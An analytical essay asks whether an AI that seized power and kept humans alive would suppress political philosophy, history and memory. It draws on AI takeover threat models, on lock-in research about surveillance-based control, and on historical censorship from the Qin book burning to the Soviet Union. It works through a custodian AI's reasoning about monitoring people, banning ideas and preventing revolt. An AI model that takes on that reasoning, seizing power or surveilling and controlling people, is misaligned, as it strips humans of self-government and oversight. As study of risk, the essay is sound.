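# Whether an AI That Kept Humans Alive Would Suppress Political Thought, History and Memory

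## Life under an AI custodian, and why ideas come into question

An AI custodian is an AI, or a group of AIs, that holds all effective power and keeps humans alive under its control. No such system exists. Writers on AI risk discuss it as one possible result of a takeover, in which AIs whose aims go against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. These writers mostly ask whether anyone would survive. They give less thought to custody, the condition of humans who survive under such an AI, and very little to what those humans could read, remember and argue about.

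The idea of an AI custodian predates today's language models. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, and in several of them an AI rules over living people. In "Zookeeper", an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In "Benevolent Dictator", everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. In "Protector God", the AI intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. The futures therefore differ in what people know about their situation as well as in how they live, and the arrangement in "Protector God" would fail if everyone learned the truth.

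### Why an AI might keep anyone alive

An AI that was merely indifferent to humans would probably kill everyone. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues that AIs with full power and no reason to keep humans alive would wipe them out as a by-product of industrial growth, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for energy and material. Nate Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI which enclosed the sun to collect its energy would leave the Earth to freeze.

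An AI would therefore need a motive to keep humans alive, and Greenblatt argues that a very small one could be enough. Sparing people would mainly delay an expanding AI. It could build at full speed until it was able to make shelters, pause to move people into them, and then continue. He estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. The delay matters because the universe is expanding, and galaxies that the AI does not reach in time become permanently unreachable. But he puts the loss at well under one billionth of the resources that the AIs would eventually hold. Leaving the Earth intact would mean a larger loss, though probably still less than a billionth.

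The AI's motive for keeping humans alive could be slight concern for them, perhaps left over from training on human writing. It could also be trade, since an alien civilisation that the AI meets later might want humans preserved and offer something in return. Some theorists also take seriously acausal trade, in which two parties never meet but each predicts what the other would do in return for a favour and acts on that prediction. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied under Soares's post, suggested that humans who kept control of their own world might simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that cannot rule out being in such a simulation therefore has a reason to behave kindly. When a reader asked how he would divide the odds between the two motives, Greenblatt guessed 60% trade and 40% concern, but said he didn't really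 know. The motive matters for culture because a trading partner may want something quite different from what an AI that cares about humans would want.

If AIs take over, Greenblatt guesses that about half of the people now living would die and that extinction is about 25% likely. He starts with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive fails anyway, for instance because the AIs are impatient or racing one another. That leaves a roughly 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. The AIs might also have a much larger motive, or might not want to expand fast, and after raising the odds of survival a little for each, he puts extinction through industrial growth at 15%. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing, and about 5% for killing during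 the takeover. In the remaining three quarters of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die from all causes, which brings the expected death toll to about half. All the inputs are guesses, and Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects worse, putting expected deaths at around 89%, again conditional on takeover. He thinks Greenblatt leaves out the human response. In his view, people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight desperately, and either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He sees few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions and lets the rest live. He compares this to air crashes. About half of those that kill anyone kill everybody on board, and only a small minority kill around half the passengers.

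Soares objects that making an AI care even a tiny bit about humans, in a way that lasts as the AI becomes more capable and reflects on its aims, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that a slight preference for humans would mix with the AI's other preferences, much as people who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children. The AI might preserve a version of humanity that it had altered to its taste. They also don't expect humans to survive by being useful. On another page of the supplement, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, they point out that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, even though horses still had some economic use. A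 pseudonymous essayist, A. Nobody, also thinks extinction is by far the most likely result but allows one exception, in which an AI keeps humans as caretakers and a last line of defence.

Much of this dispute is about what "caring a little" means. An AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, yet still prefer one more solar system full of computers to having humans. If it places only a small fixed value on humans, it will find another use for their resources that it values more. Greenblatt's argument requires an AI that will give up a small share of whatever it owns. He finds this kind of caring fairly natural because people show it, but his critics reply that people are a single example.

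The forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful than any of them. It treats survival without power as a likely outcome, and a comfortable one, because a mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour and so no motive to treat people like factory-farmed animals. The essay compares humanity to an imaginary octopus civilisation, which humans would probably not let die out if saving it were "trivially cheap and completely safe to ensure". The cost arguments above address the first of these conditions. The second, safety, would give an AI custodian a reason to impose rules on the people it keeps alive.

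These numbers don't show how likely custody is, but they don't rule it out. Levin's 89% counts deaths, and a takeover that killed nine people in ten could still leave hundreds of millions under an AI's control. His worst category includes both extinction and cases in which a tiny fraction of humanity lives on "in zoo-like conditions of total disempowerment", which would also be custody. Soares is more doubtful about the kind of custody discussed here. When a commenter asked him about humanity being confined to the solar system and "shackled forever to a low tech level", he gave that outcome a low probability.

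### What a custodian would fear from humans

The obvious danger humans pose to an AI custodian is that, having just built one superintelligence, they could build a rival. Soares points out that the second AI might be a real problem for the first even if humans on their own were not. He thinks this gives an AI a reason to kill everyone, since taking people apart seems easier than watching them well enough to catch every attempt. A custodian by definition keeps people alive, so it still faces this danger.

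A reader of Greenblatt's notes observed that an AI only a little smarter than humanity has to worry about missiles and sabotage as well as a competing AI. Nuclear weapons can wreck power stations and data centres, so a custodian would hardly leave them in human hands. It would have less to fear from an engineered disease, which kills people but leaves machines running. But if the custodian wanted its humans alive, for their own sake or for a buyer, a plague that one group released on another would kill the people it was guarding.

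Escape is a slower danger to the custodian. People who got beyond its reach, on a ship or in a hidden settlement, could work on a rival or a weapon. They might also claim resources the custodian wanted.

How much any of this would trouble an AI depends on how far ahead of humans it is. Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious inconvenience from humans below one in a billion. On that view, a mature custodian could safely be relaxed. But Greenblatt notes that an AI which does not yet dominate completely might improve its odds of keeping power by killing most people. If so, the years just after a takeover would be the most dangerous for humans, and an AI that spared them would have the most reason to be strict during those years.

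Technology is the natural thing to restrict because a rival AI, a bomb and a spacecraft all need equipment. Training an AI takes chips and a great deal of electricity, a warhead takes fissile material, and a ship takes a launch site. These things are bulky and traceable, and a custodian could confiscate them or build controls into them. In "Gatekeeper", another of the scenarios in Conn's summary, the AI's only goal is to prevent a second superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. Helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans are abundant, so life need not be primitive, but technological progress is "forever stymied".

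Here, "tools" means the technology and technical knowledge that humans could use to harm or rival the custodian, including both a chip factory and the textbook that explains how to run one. Banning tools therefore restricts some of what people may learn, and a good part of physics, biology and computer science would probably be banned.

### The ideas in doubt

A custodian that interfered as little as necessary would close humans' laboratories but would seem to have no reason to remove novels, poetry, the history of Rome or arguments about free will from their libraries, since none of these can be used to build a computer. This reasoning assumes that ideas, meaning political philosophy, history and memory as distinct from tools, are harmless to a ruler that no human army could defeat.

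Three kinds of ideas make the assumption doubtful. One is memory of the takeover and of the world before it, including the fact that humans once governed themselves. Another is political philosophy that justifies resistance, such as John Locke's argument that a people may remove a ruler who betrays their trust. The third is the history of successful revolts, such as the Haitian Revolution, in which enslaved people drove out a colonial power. These ideas don't tell anyone how to make a weapon, but they could give people a reason to want one, and a custodian might judge it safer to curb the desire for weapons as well as the ability to make them.

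How much people would lose under an AI custodian depends largely on whether it suppresses ideas as well as dangerous technology. If it banned only the technology, science would stop or shrink to what is safe, but people could still write, argue about justice, change their minds about how to treat one another and teach their children what happened. Moral and cultural life could continue for as long as there were people, which might be a very long time. If it suppressed ideas too, people might be healthy and well fed but have no means of knowing what they had lost. Yudkowsky and Soares describe cases in between, as illustrations and not forecasts. In one, an AI governs humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however badly those values come to fit. In another, it lets people change but steers the change towards its own odd preferences. Both AIs would have to interfere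 with human argument, because argument is one of the ways people outgrow their values.

### What can count as evidence

No AI custodian exists to observe, so all the evidence is indirect. Much of it consists of arguments that infer what a custodian would do from what it would want and fear. These arguments depend on their premises about the AI, and they usually assume that it calculates well. Levin doubts that assumption. He writes that when current AI systems defy humans, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or self-consciously malicious persona, and he expects some future cases to resemble that more than careful calculation.

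The long and detailed record of human censorship offers some evidence of what an AI custodian would do, but that evidence may be weak because the rulers were human. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), a study of how advanced AI could make institutions last, lists foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or societal changes that favour new values, and internal rebellion among the past sources of instability. An AI that held all power on Earth would face no foreign human army and would not grow old. It also wouldn't need its subjects to work, pay taxes or serve as guards.

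Experiments can show how information affects political behaviour, for example whether people who learn something about their government become more willing to protest. The people in these experiments live under governments that protest can sometimes influence. The results are relevant to how humans in custody might react to a forbidden book, but they don't show whether the custodian would have any reason to care.

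These kinds of evidence concern different acts, so the terms need defining. Suppression is any deliberate act that keeps people from learning, believing or passing on something, whether by banning it, burying it under other material or falsifying it. Censorship is the narrower practice of removing material or punishing people who share it. Monitoring means watching what people do and stopping dangerous acts, without limiting what they may know. Whether monitoring alone would satisfy a careful custodian is disputed. None of the three directly alters people's brains. Rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI would be a separate act, which Greenblatt counts as a form of death.

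In the study of politics, collective action is action that works only if many people join in, as a general strike does. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A thousand people may each privately remember the takeover and still do nothing, because none of them can tell whether the others remember it too.

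## The argument that a careful custodian would control ideas as well as tools

In Book V of *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle described how tyrants stayed in power. They killed men of spirit and banned clubs, common meals, education and meetings for literary discussion. They employed spies and set friends against each other. They also kept people poor and busy with heavy taxes and building works such as the pyramids of Egypt. Aristotle thought these methods served three aims. A tyrant wants his subjects humbled, because people without spirit don't conspire. He wants them to distrust one another, because tyrants don't fall until people begin to have confidence in each other. And he wants them powerless, because people without power won't try to overthrow him.

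A successful revolt takes a motive, some coordination among the rebels, and the means to win. Confiscating tools takes away the means. Banning education or literary meetings targets motive and coordination, since people who study and talk together may gain courage and learn whom they can trust. On this argument, a careful custodian would suppress ideas too, rather than rely on confiscating tools alone.

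The remark that nobody attempts the impossible weakens this case a little. Most people who can see they have no way of winning won't try, so removing the means also removes much of the motive. Some would still try, because they misjudge their chances or act out of rage. Aristotle himself thought the most dangerous assassins were those who do not care whether they survive, as long as they succeed.

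### The argument and a worked example

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The custodian wants the risk of a successful revolt to be very low for a very long time.
2. That risk is the chance that people attempt a revolt, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds.
3. Political philosophy, history and memory make attempts more likely.
4. Suppressing them would cost the custodian little.
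5. So a careful custodian would suppress them.

The risk of a successful revolt builds up over time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a one-in-ten chance each year that somebody attempts a revolt, and that each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of success. The risk in one year is then one in ten billion. Over *N* years, the chance of at least one successful revolt is 1 − (1 − *a* × *s*)^*N*, where *a* is the yearly chance of an attempt and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

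| Length of custody | Risk with these numbers | Risk if attempts are ten times rarer, or ten times less likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 1 billion years | 9.5% | 1% |
| 5 billion years (about the remaining life of the Sun) | 39% | 5% |
| 1 trillion years | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A custodian could ignore a risk this small if it planned only a million years ahead, but probably not if it planned a billion years ahead. In either case, making attempts at revolt ten times rarer would help it as much as making them ten times less likely to succeed, because only the product of their frequency and their chance of success matters. The risk of revolt therefore gives the custodian a reason to act, but not to suppress ideas in particular. It would presumably choose whichever reduction was easier to achieve.

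Over the longest periods, reducing the number of attempts looks like the harder approach. To keep the total risk over a trillion years to 1%, the custodian would need a yearly risk of about one in a hundred trillion, ten thousand times lower than in the example. If the whole reduction had to come from changing people's motives, attempts would have to be about 100,000 years apart. No policy on books and schools seems likely to achieve that while people remained recognisably human.

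### How well the premises hold up

There are decent reasons to think an AI would want long-lasting security. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an agent which always values more resources, and cares as much about the distant future as about the present, would find long-term stability "a critical purchase". An agent that is easily satisfied might also seek stability, because a society with advanced AI could be so rich that the resources required would hardly matter. An AI could do this in stages, securing the next few decades first and then using that time to secure the next few centuries.

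How low the risk would have to be depends on why the custodian keeps people alive. Greenblatt's argument that humans could survive through slight concern relies on their survival taking less than a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources. A 0.01% chance of losing everything is a hundred thousand times larger than that, so an AI that spared people only because it took so few resources would not accept the chance. It would have to reduce the risk to around a billionth or stop keeping people. In the example, over a million years, that means a success rate of one in a hundred trillion per attempt. This suggests that an AI that cares only slightly about humans would be a stricter ruler than one that cares a lot, since it has less reason to tolerate danger from them.

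This calculation assumes that the custodian would lose everything in a successful revolt, which may be true only at first. After it had spread to other stars, rebels who took the Earth would have taken only a very small part of what it owned. Finnveden and colleagues note, for instance, that unauthorised space travel would probably stop being a danger to a ruler that already controlled all the accessible resources in space. As the custodian expanded, a revolt could do it less damage, and it would have less reason to ban ideas to prevent one.

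The formula for the risk is also too simple because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whereas a custodian could learn from each failure. Finnveden and colleagues expect a ruling institution that notices a mistake to adapt so that it is less likely to happen again. If each failed attempt made the next one just 1% less likely to succeed than the one before, the risks from all future attempts would add up to only a hundred times the original one-in-a-billion chance, or one in ten million, however long custody lasted. Making attempts rarer would spread this risk over more years without lowering the total. Rebels could learn as well, provided they knew why earlier attempts had failed.

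Attempts also differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose that 99 of every hundred attempts are riots with no chance of success, and the other is a secret project to build a rival AI, with a one-in-ten-million chance. The average chance of success is still one in a billion, so every figure in the table stays the same. But a ban on political books that prevented every riot and none of the secret projects would not make the custodian any safer. Suppressing ideas reduces the risk only if it stops the few people who could do real damage, and their motives may not depend on those ideas.

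In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers how human governments could deal with technologies that would let ordinary individuals kill on an enormous scale. Some people would use such a technology whatever the punishment, and he suggests that halving their number might reduce the risk by 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether it would take one such person or many thousands to devastate civilisation. Halving their number prevents a disaster only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one, which is a small part of the possible range. He concludes that changing people's motives would give very partial protection at best, short of re-engineering human nature across the world.

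Bostrom's case resembles the last row of the table, where there are so many chances of disaster that making attempts ten times rarer still leaves too many. In the first two rows, the same change makes the risk about ten times smaller. Controlling motives is therefore worth most to a ruler who has already used other means to make attempts very unlikely to succeed. A custodian that let people have dangerous tools could not make itself safe by banning political works such as Locke's.

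Whether ideas lead to attempts is partly an empirical question, but Aristotle gives a reason to think that other causes matter too. He advises tyrants to take special precautions against people who think that they, or someone they care for, have been insulted, because angry people stop thinking of their own safety. If the custodian had killed a man's brother, the man would not need a theory of legitimate government to hate it. A custodian that wanted fewer attempts might therefore do better to avoid giving offence than to remove books, and removing books would itself offend some people.

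Aristotle describes a second way to preserve a tyranny, almost the opposite of using spies and banning clubs. The tyrant behaves like a king or a steward. He accounts for public money, honours people of merit so well that they think they could expect no better under a free government, leaves punishment to officers and courts, and does not take what belongs to his subjects. Rich and poor both come to believe that his rule protects them from each other. Aristotle thinks that this tyrant will rule better people, "whose spirits are not crushed", and that his power will last longer. But he says the tyrant must keep enough power to rule people whether they like him or not.

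An AI custodian would find this gentler method easier than any Greek tyrant did. It could make everyone rich without taxing anybody, and it would not be tempted into the drunkenness and sexual outrages that Aristotle warns against. Aristotle's condition that the tyrant keep his power corresponds to a ban on dangerous tools. His second tyrant is fairly close to a custodian that controls tools and leaves ideas alone, although he too manages what people believe about him, since Aristotle says he should act, "or appear to act", as a king would.

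The equipment for suppressing ideas would take almost none of a custodian's resources. Keeping an idea suppressed is harder, because people can think of it again. Bostrom calls censoring dangerous technical information "at best a stopgap measure" for this reason, since others may rediscover what the censor has hidden. The objection applies well to political philosophy. Anyone who resents a ruler can work out that rulers need a justification, so a custodian that burned every copy of Locke would have to go on preventing people from having similar thoughts. The objection applies less well to history, because nobody can deduce that there was once a revolution in Haiti. Censorship would also damage human culture, which matters if that culture is part of what the custodian wants to keep.

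### Monitoring as a substitute for censorship

If all that matters is the number of attempts multiplied by their chance of success, the custodian could let people think what they like and make sure that no attempt succeeds. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a powerful enough ruler could do this. They ask how a "dominant institution" could fall if it had uncontested military and economic power, could produce any number of reliably loyal AIs, and tried to stay in power for as long as possible.

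Some past rebellions succeeded because people the state depended on, such as soldiers, joined in or stood aside. If loyal AIs did every essential job, no human would be in a position to do this. Other rebellions succeeded even though the state's supporters fought them, but a wide enough gap in power would make that impossible too. People also couldn't harm the institution by refusing to work, so they would have to do something actively destructive.

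Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do any task at least as well as a person) would need to prevent very few actions, namely building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival institution, and escaping into space. Enough surveillance to prevent these could plausibly be all it needed. Governments today commonly limit the spread of ideas as well, but the authors say that this "seems much less necessary in an AGI-controlled society". An institution that people cannot threaten has little or no reason to care what they believe. The authors add that stopping revolutions need not make people powerless, since the institution could still let them change things by voting.

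They consider this part of their argument more speculative than their claim that control is possible at all. Their argument is also about institutions that people might deliberately set up with AIs loyal to a chosen goal, and they say they will not discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. Applying the argument to a custodian requires assuming that it can trust its own copies and any new AIs it builds. That is probably reasonable for a mature custodian, but it may be wrong in the first years, especially if several AIs with different aims carried out the takeover.

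Monitoring is unlikely to be too expensive. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning one human-level AI to watch each person at all times, though they think stability would require far less. At 2022 prices, renting computing power at least comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, or roughly $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and advanced AI would probably speed up the fall while making society much richer. They conclude that even constant surveillance of everyone would take a small fraction of what an AI-run economy could produce.

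Bostrom describes a cheaper system for human governments, without recommending that anyone build it. Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software would classify what the wearer was doing, and human officers would look only at the feeds that seemed suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person per year, watching the whole world would take less than 1% of its economic output. He thinks most other precautions are weaker. Restricting materials, for instance, works for a bomb that needs enriched uranium but would fail if somebody found a way to make one from glass, metal and batteries. A custodian that had only confiscated dangerous equipment would be vulnerable to such a discovery, whereas one that also watched what people were doing could step in while they were assembling the parts.

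Computer attacks may be harder to stop by controlling equipment, because they need so little of it. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about destructive attacks. A hack that would do only local damage in a divided world might do wider damage in a world with a single centre of power. A custodian could build controls into every computer that humans used, but its safety would then depend on those controls having no flaws.

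In a discussion under Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, two commenters argued about how long monitoring could work. One thought ruling AIs could easily assign each human many small "superintelligent drone police" that would watch constantly and restrain any dangerous physical act. The AIs would also put controls into all computers and robots. People could otherwise live as they pleased, with tremendous wealth and technology, and the arrangement would use a tiny part of the solar system's resources.

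The other commenter doubted that this would hold for 10^36 years, a rough figure for how long life could last in the universe. In that time, a genius like Srinivasa Ramanujan, the largely self-taught Indian mathematician, might work out in his head how to write an AI and share the idea. People might then run it in a hidden place, or on some unexpected material, without the drones noticing. The commenter was also unsure that an AI with a trillion times the computing power of a new rival could treat it as a mere nuisance, as an army of a billion soldiers could treat an army of a hundred.

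Over 10^36 years, any fixed yearly risk that is not extremely small becomes a near certainty. Keeping the total risk to 1% would require a yearly risk of about one in 10^38. This is a serious objection to the claim that monitoring could be perfect, but it does little to support a ban on political ideas. The genius in the story needs mathematics and a hiding place. He might want to free humanity, or he might find the problem interesting. Banning every history of revolution would not stop him if he were only curious, and if he wanted to free humanity, seeing the drones might be motive enough. If the custodian feared him enough to limit what people could learn, it would start with mathematics and computer science, which are tools.

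The story also assumes that the custodian does not improve, although it would have as much time to do so as the humans. Its drones could monitor what people discussed and wrote down, and once the custodian knew that someone was interested in hidden computation, it could search for any. The remaining danger comes from thoughts that leave no outward trace until it is too late for the custodian to respond. A custodian that could not tolerate that danger would have to read or change people's minds, or keep them from learning enough to have such thoughts.

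Monitoring may suppress ideas even when nobody has banned them. Aristotle observed that fear of informers keeps people from speaking their minds. Bostrom likewise worries that people who believe everything they say is on the record would become guarded and "blandly conventional". Both describe surveillance by other humans, though, and much of the fear is of what those humans will do with what they hear. If the custodian told nobody what its drones had recorded, and went for generations without punishing anyone for an opinion, people might come to take little notice of the drones. But they would need to believe that this would never change, which the custodian could not easily prove.

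### When monitoring might not be enough

Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could leave ideas alone, with two partial exceptions. One concerns knowledge of particular technologies. For example, the institution might run on a less capable kind of AI because that kind has more stable goals, and it would then have to restrict tools by stopping anyone from developing a more capable kind.

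The other exception concerns the AIs' own values. An AI that keeps learning may come across an argument that changes what it wants. The institution might therefore stop its AIs from investigating unnecessary philosophical questions and, if it had the power, stop everybody else too. Even values that would prove incoherent on reflection could then survive indefinitely, because nobody would be allowed to reflect on them. Finnveden and colleagues think it unlikely that the AIs' stability would depend on what they hear. If it did, the most dangerous material would be arguments about ethics, identity or the meaning of the custodian's goals. A work of political history, such as an account of the Haitian Revolution, would be dangerous only if it led one of the AIs to sympathise with the slaves.

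Monitoring would make this problem worse, because an AI that watches people all day is exposed to their arguments. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently returning AIs to an earlier, tested state, and using simpler systems to recognise troublesome arguments so that more capable systems never process them. A custodian could use these protections, for example by resetting its drones every evening, without silencing anyone. It would have to ban the arguments only if the protections were unreliable, or if it was too cautious to depend on them.

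A custodian might also doubt that its watchers would catch everything. Suppose each watcher misses one dangerous act in ten and the misses are independent. Nine watchers would then all miss the same act one time in a billion, and adding a tenth would make that ten times less likely. Adding a watcher would be far easier than getting the same reduction by controlling what billions of people read. But if the watchers are copies of one AI, they may all have the same blind spot, in which case the tenth would miss whatever the other nine missed. The custodian could build watchers of several different designs, but could never be certain it had found every weakness they shared.

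This makes the argument for suppressing ideas stronger than the simple formula does. People who have never thought of rebelling don't search for blind spots in the surveillance, so a limit on ideas might protect the custodian even where all its watchers fail. Treating people well would offer some of the same protection, for the reasons Aristotle gives, but a very cautious custodian might do both. If it already had several drones beside every person looking for weapons, they could look for forbidden books too with hardly any more equipment. Even a very small gain in safety could then justify a ban, unless the custodian had its own reason to want people to keep the books.

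## Why human rulers fear ideas, and whether an AI would

Human rulers have banned books for more than two thousand years, often while leaving technical knowledge alone. Their record would be a good guide to what an AI custodian would do if it had the same reasons to fear ideas. But human rulers need other people to obey them, and an AI that could do without human soldiers and workers might have much less to fear from what people read.

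### The Qin book burning

In 221 BC the king of Qin finished conquering the rival Chinese states and became the First Emperor. His government melted down the defeated states' weapons and cast them into bells and statues. In 213 BC his chancellor, Li Si, targeted their books. The main account comes from Sima Qian, who wrote more than a century later as a court historian for the Han dynasty, which had replaced the Qin.

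Sima Qian reports that Li Si proposed burning every historical record except Qin's own. Everyone except the court's official scholars had to hand over any copies of the *Classic of Poetry*, the *Classic of History* and the writings of the philosophical schools to local officials for burning. The penalty for discussing the two classics was public execution, and the penalty for using the past to criticise the present was the execution of the offender's family. Officials who saw a violation and did not report it were equally guilty, and people who still had forbidden books after thirty days faced tattooing and forced labour on the Great Wall. Books on medicine, divination, agriculture and forestry were exempt. Anyone who wanted to study law had to learn it from officials.

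The old poems and histories were full of stories about virtuous kings, and Li Si feared that readers would compare the present with the past and grow dissatisfied. Many philosophers recommended ways of governing that did not suit the empire. Li Si wanted only the state to have these writings. The official scholars could keep their copies, and the imperial archives held others.

The next year, according to Sima Qian, the emperor had more than 460 scholars in the capital killed. His eldest son, Fusu, warned that such harsh punishment might cause unrest, and the emperor sent him to the frontier.

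Historians disagree about how much of this happened. Michael Nylan thinks the evidence does not support the legend. The Qin court employed specialists in the two classics, so it cannot have wanted to destroy those texts, and Han scholars had a motive to slander the dynasty that theirs had defeated. She suggests that the story may have grown out of the fire that destroyed the Qin palace and many books when the dynasty fell. Martin Kern adds that writers of the Qin and early Han often quote both classics, which they could hardly have done after a thorough burning. The killings are more doubtful still. No text before Sima Qian's mentions them, and the detail that the emperor buried the scholars alive comes from later readers who misunderstood his word for killing.

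In another well-known story, a scholar named Fu Sheng hid the *Classic of History* in the wall of his house and could recover only 29 chapters after the wars that ended the dynasty. It is a little odd that he needed to hide it, because the edict allowed the court's official scholars, including him, to keep their books.

The evidence of lasting damage concerns writing from the states that Qin conquered. Yuri Pines looked for patriotic literature from these states and could trace only two songs, both from the southern state of Chu. Works that imagined a single eternal empire survived. On this view, the Qin wanted to make unity look like an ancient ideal that everyone had always shared, and they succeeded, perhaps better than they expected. The conquered states' own histories are also among the worst losses of the period, though nobody knows how many of them officials burned in 213 BC and how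 many were lost later in the palace fire.

These measures did not save the Qin dynasty, which had fallen by 206 BC. The first revolt broke out in 209 BC among conscripts who were late for duty and, by Sima Qian's account, expected to be executed for it. The early Han writer Jia Yi described rebels cutting down trees to make weapons. About a thousand years later, the poet Zhang Jie wrote that the ashes in the book pits were not yet cold when the disorder began, and that the rebel leaders Liu Bang and Xiang Yu turned out not to be readers.

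Zhang's joke is more accurate about the books than about the ideas in them. Xiang Yu came from a family of Chu generals, and his uncle put a descendant of the old Chu kings on a throne to rally support. People in Chu remembered their state without reading about it. Li Si therefore seems to have been right that loyalty to the conquered states was dangerous, but he could not remove it in a few years by burning histories. A ban might work better on people whose grandparents had also grown up under it. The Qin fell too soon to test this, but an AI custodian could easily keep a ban in place for that long.

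### Rulers who kept the science and policed the history

Later governments often made exemptions like Li Si's. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, restricted foreign books for decades to keep Christianity out. In 1720 the shogun Yoshimune relaxed the rules to admit works on Western science that did not teach Christianity, partly because he wanted a more accurate calendar. Scholars then studied Dutch medicine and astronomy, and in 1774 a group of physicians published a Japanese translation of a European anatomy book. But in 1722 Yoshimune's government forbade publishers to print books about the Tokugawa family and restricted unorthodox new works. In 1792 the authorities confined the scholar Hayashi Shihei to his home for publishing a book arguing that Japan was open to attack from the sea.

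The Soviet Union promoted science on a much larger scale and policed history far more brutally. The economist Bryan Caplan notes in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that Stalin obtained nuclear weapons amazingly quickly by making them the economy's top priority. Stalin's government also arrested historians, and in 1938 it issued an official history of the Communist Party that teachers and officials had to follow. After Stalin's death, Nikita Khrushchev let some anti-Stalinist writers publish. His successors stopped public discussion of the Party's "mistakes", though they did not bring back mass killing.

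Official doctrine also constrained Soviet science. In 1948 the authorities suppressed modern genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who had Stalin's support. Physics escaped a similar campaign the following year, according to one well-known account because physicists warned that they could not build an atomic bomb without relativity and quantum theory. Rulers can protect the knowledge they need only if they recognise it, and Stalin did not recognise that he needed genetics. He needed good harvests, but he believed that Lysenko would provide them.

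The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, attacked technical knowledge and political ideas together. They emptied the cities, closed schools, abolished money and killed many educated people, including doctors, engineers and teachers. They wanted a country of rice farmers and thought political zeal could replace expertise. The Vietnamese army drove them out after less than four years, helped by former Khmer Rouge officers who had fled the regime's purges.

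These are a few well-known cases, not a survey, but the pattern has a fairly simple explanation. Human rulers need food, medicine and weapons, so most protect the people who know how to produce them. They also have to keep up with other states. Caplan argues that a totalitarian state can protect its officials from foreign ideas by cutting itself off, but it will then learn more slowly than its neighbours and may eventually become so weak that they can overthrow it at little risk. Histories and works of political philosophy contribute much less to a harvest or an army, so a ruler who finds them threatening can ban them without going hungry or losing a war.

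An AI custodian would lose little by closing human laboratories, because it would do its own research and have no rival states to keep up with. Human science would be mainly a danger to it, so it would have no reason to copy the exemptions that Li Si and Yoshimune made for useful knowledge. Whether it would copy their bans depends on why the banned books were dangerous to them.

### Government by opinion

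In his eighteenth-century essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, David Hume asked why a few people can so easily govern many. He argued that the governed are always physically stronger than their rulers, so rulers have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant people's beliefs that the government benefits them, that it has a right to its power, and that owners have a right to their property. He thought rulers depended on opinion in military despotisms as much as in free countries.

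Hume argued that a tyrant cannot rule by fear alone, because he is one man, whose own strength "can reach but a small way". People are afraid of him only because they expect others to carry out his orders. Hume similarly argued in *Of the Original Contract* that one man's strength and courage could never have brought a multitude under his command. Even a ruler with fleets and armies needs authority over the sailors and soldiers before he can use them.

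Hume allowed one exception. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his ordinary subjects like animals, whatever they thought, but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". Even the harshest government therefore depended on what some people believed, although they could be a small armed group.

Two centuries before Hume, a young French law student named Étienne de la Boétie made much the same argument with more anger. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1552, he pointed out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and needs his subjects' eyes to spy on them. He argued that they would not have to fight the tyrant. If they stopped serving him, he would collapse like a giant statue that had lost its base.

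De la Boétie gave two main reasons why people go on serving a tyrant. Those who grow up under one assume that things have always been this way. Others profit from it. Five or six people advise the tyrant, and six hundred under them share in the gains. The six hundred find posts for six thousand more, and so on, until perhaps millions have some interest in keeping him. He thought this chain of people protected a tyrant better than any bodyguard, although people in it could also kill him. He noted that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them.

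His account also explains why tyrants dislike books. He believed that books and teaching, more than anything else, help people understand their own nature and hate tyranny, and he had heard that the Ottoman sultan wanted few educated people in his lands for this reason. That report was hearsay, but the reasoning does not depend on it. If a tyrant survives because people lend him their eyes and hands, a book that persuades them to stop is as dangerous to him as a weapon.

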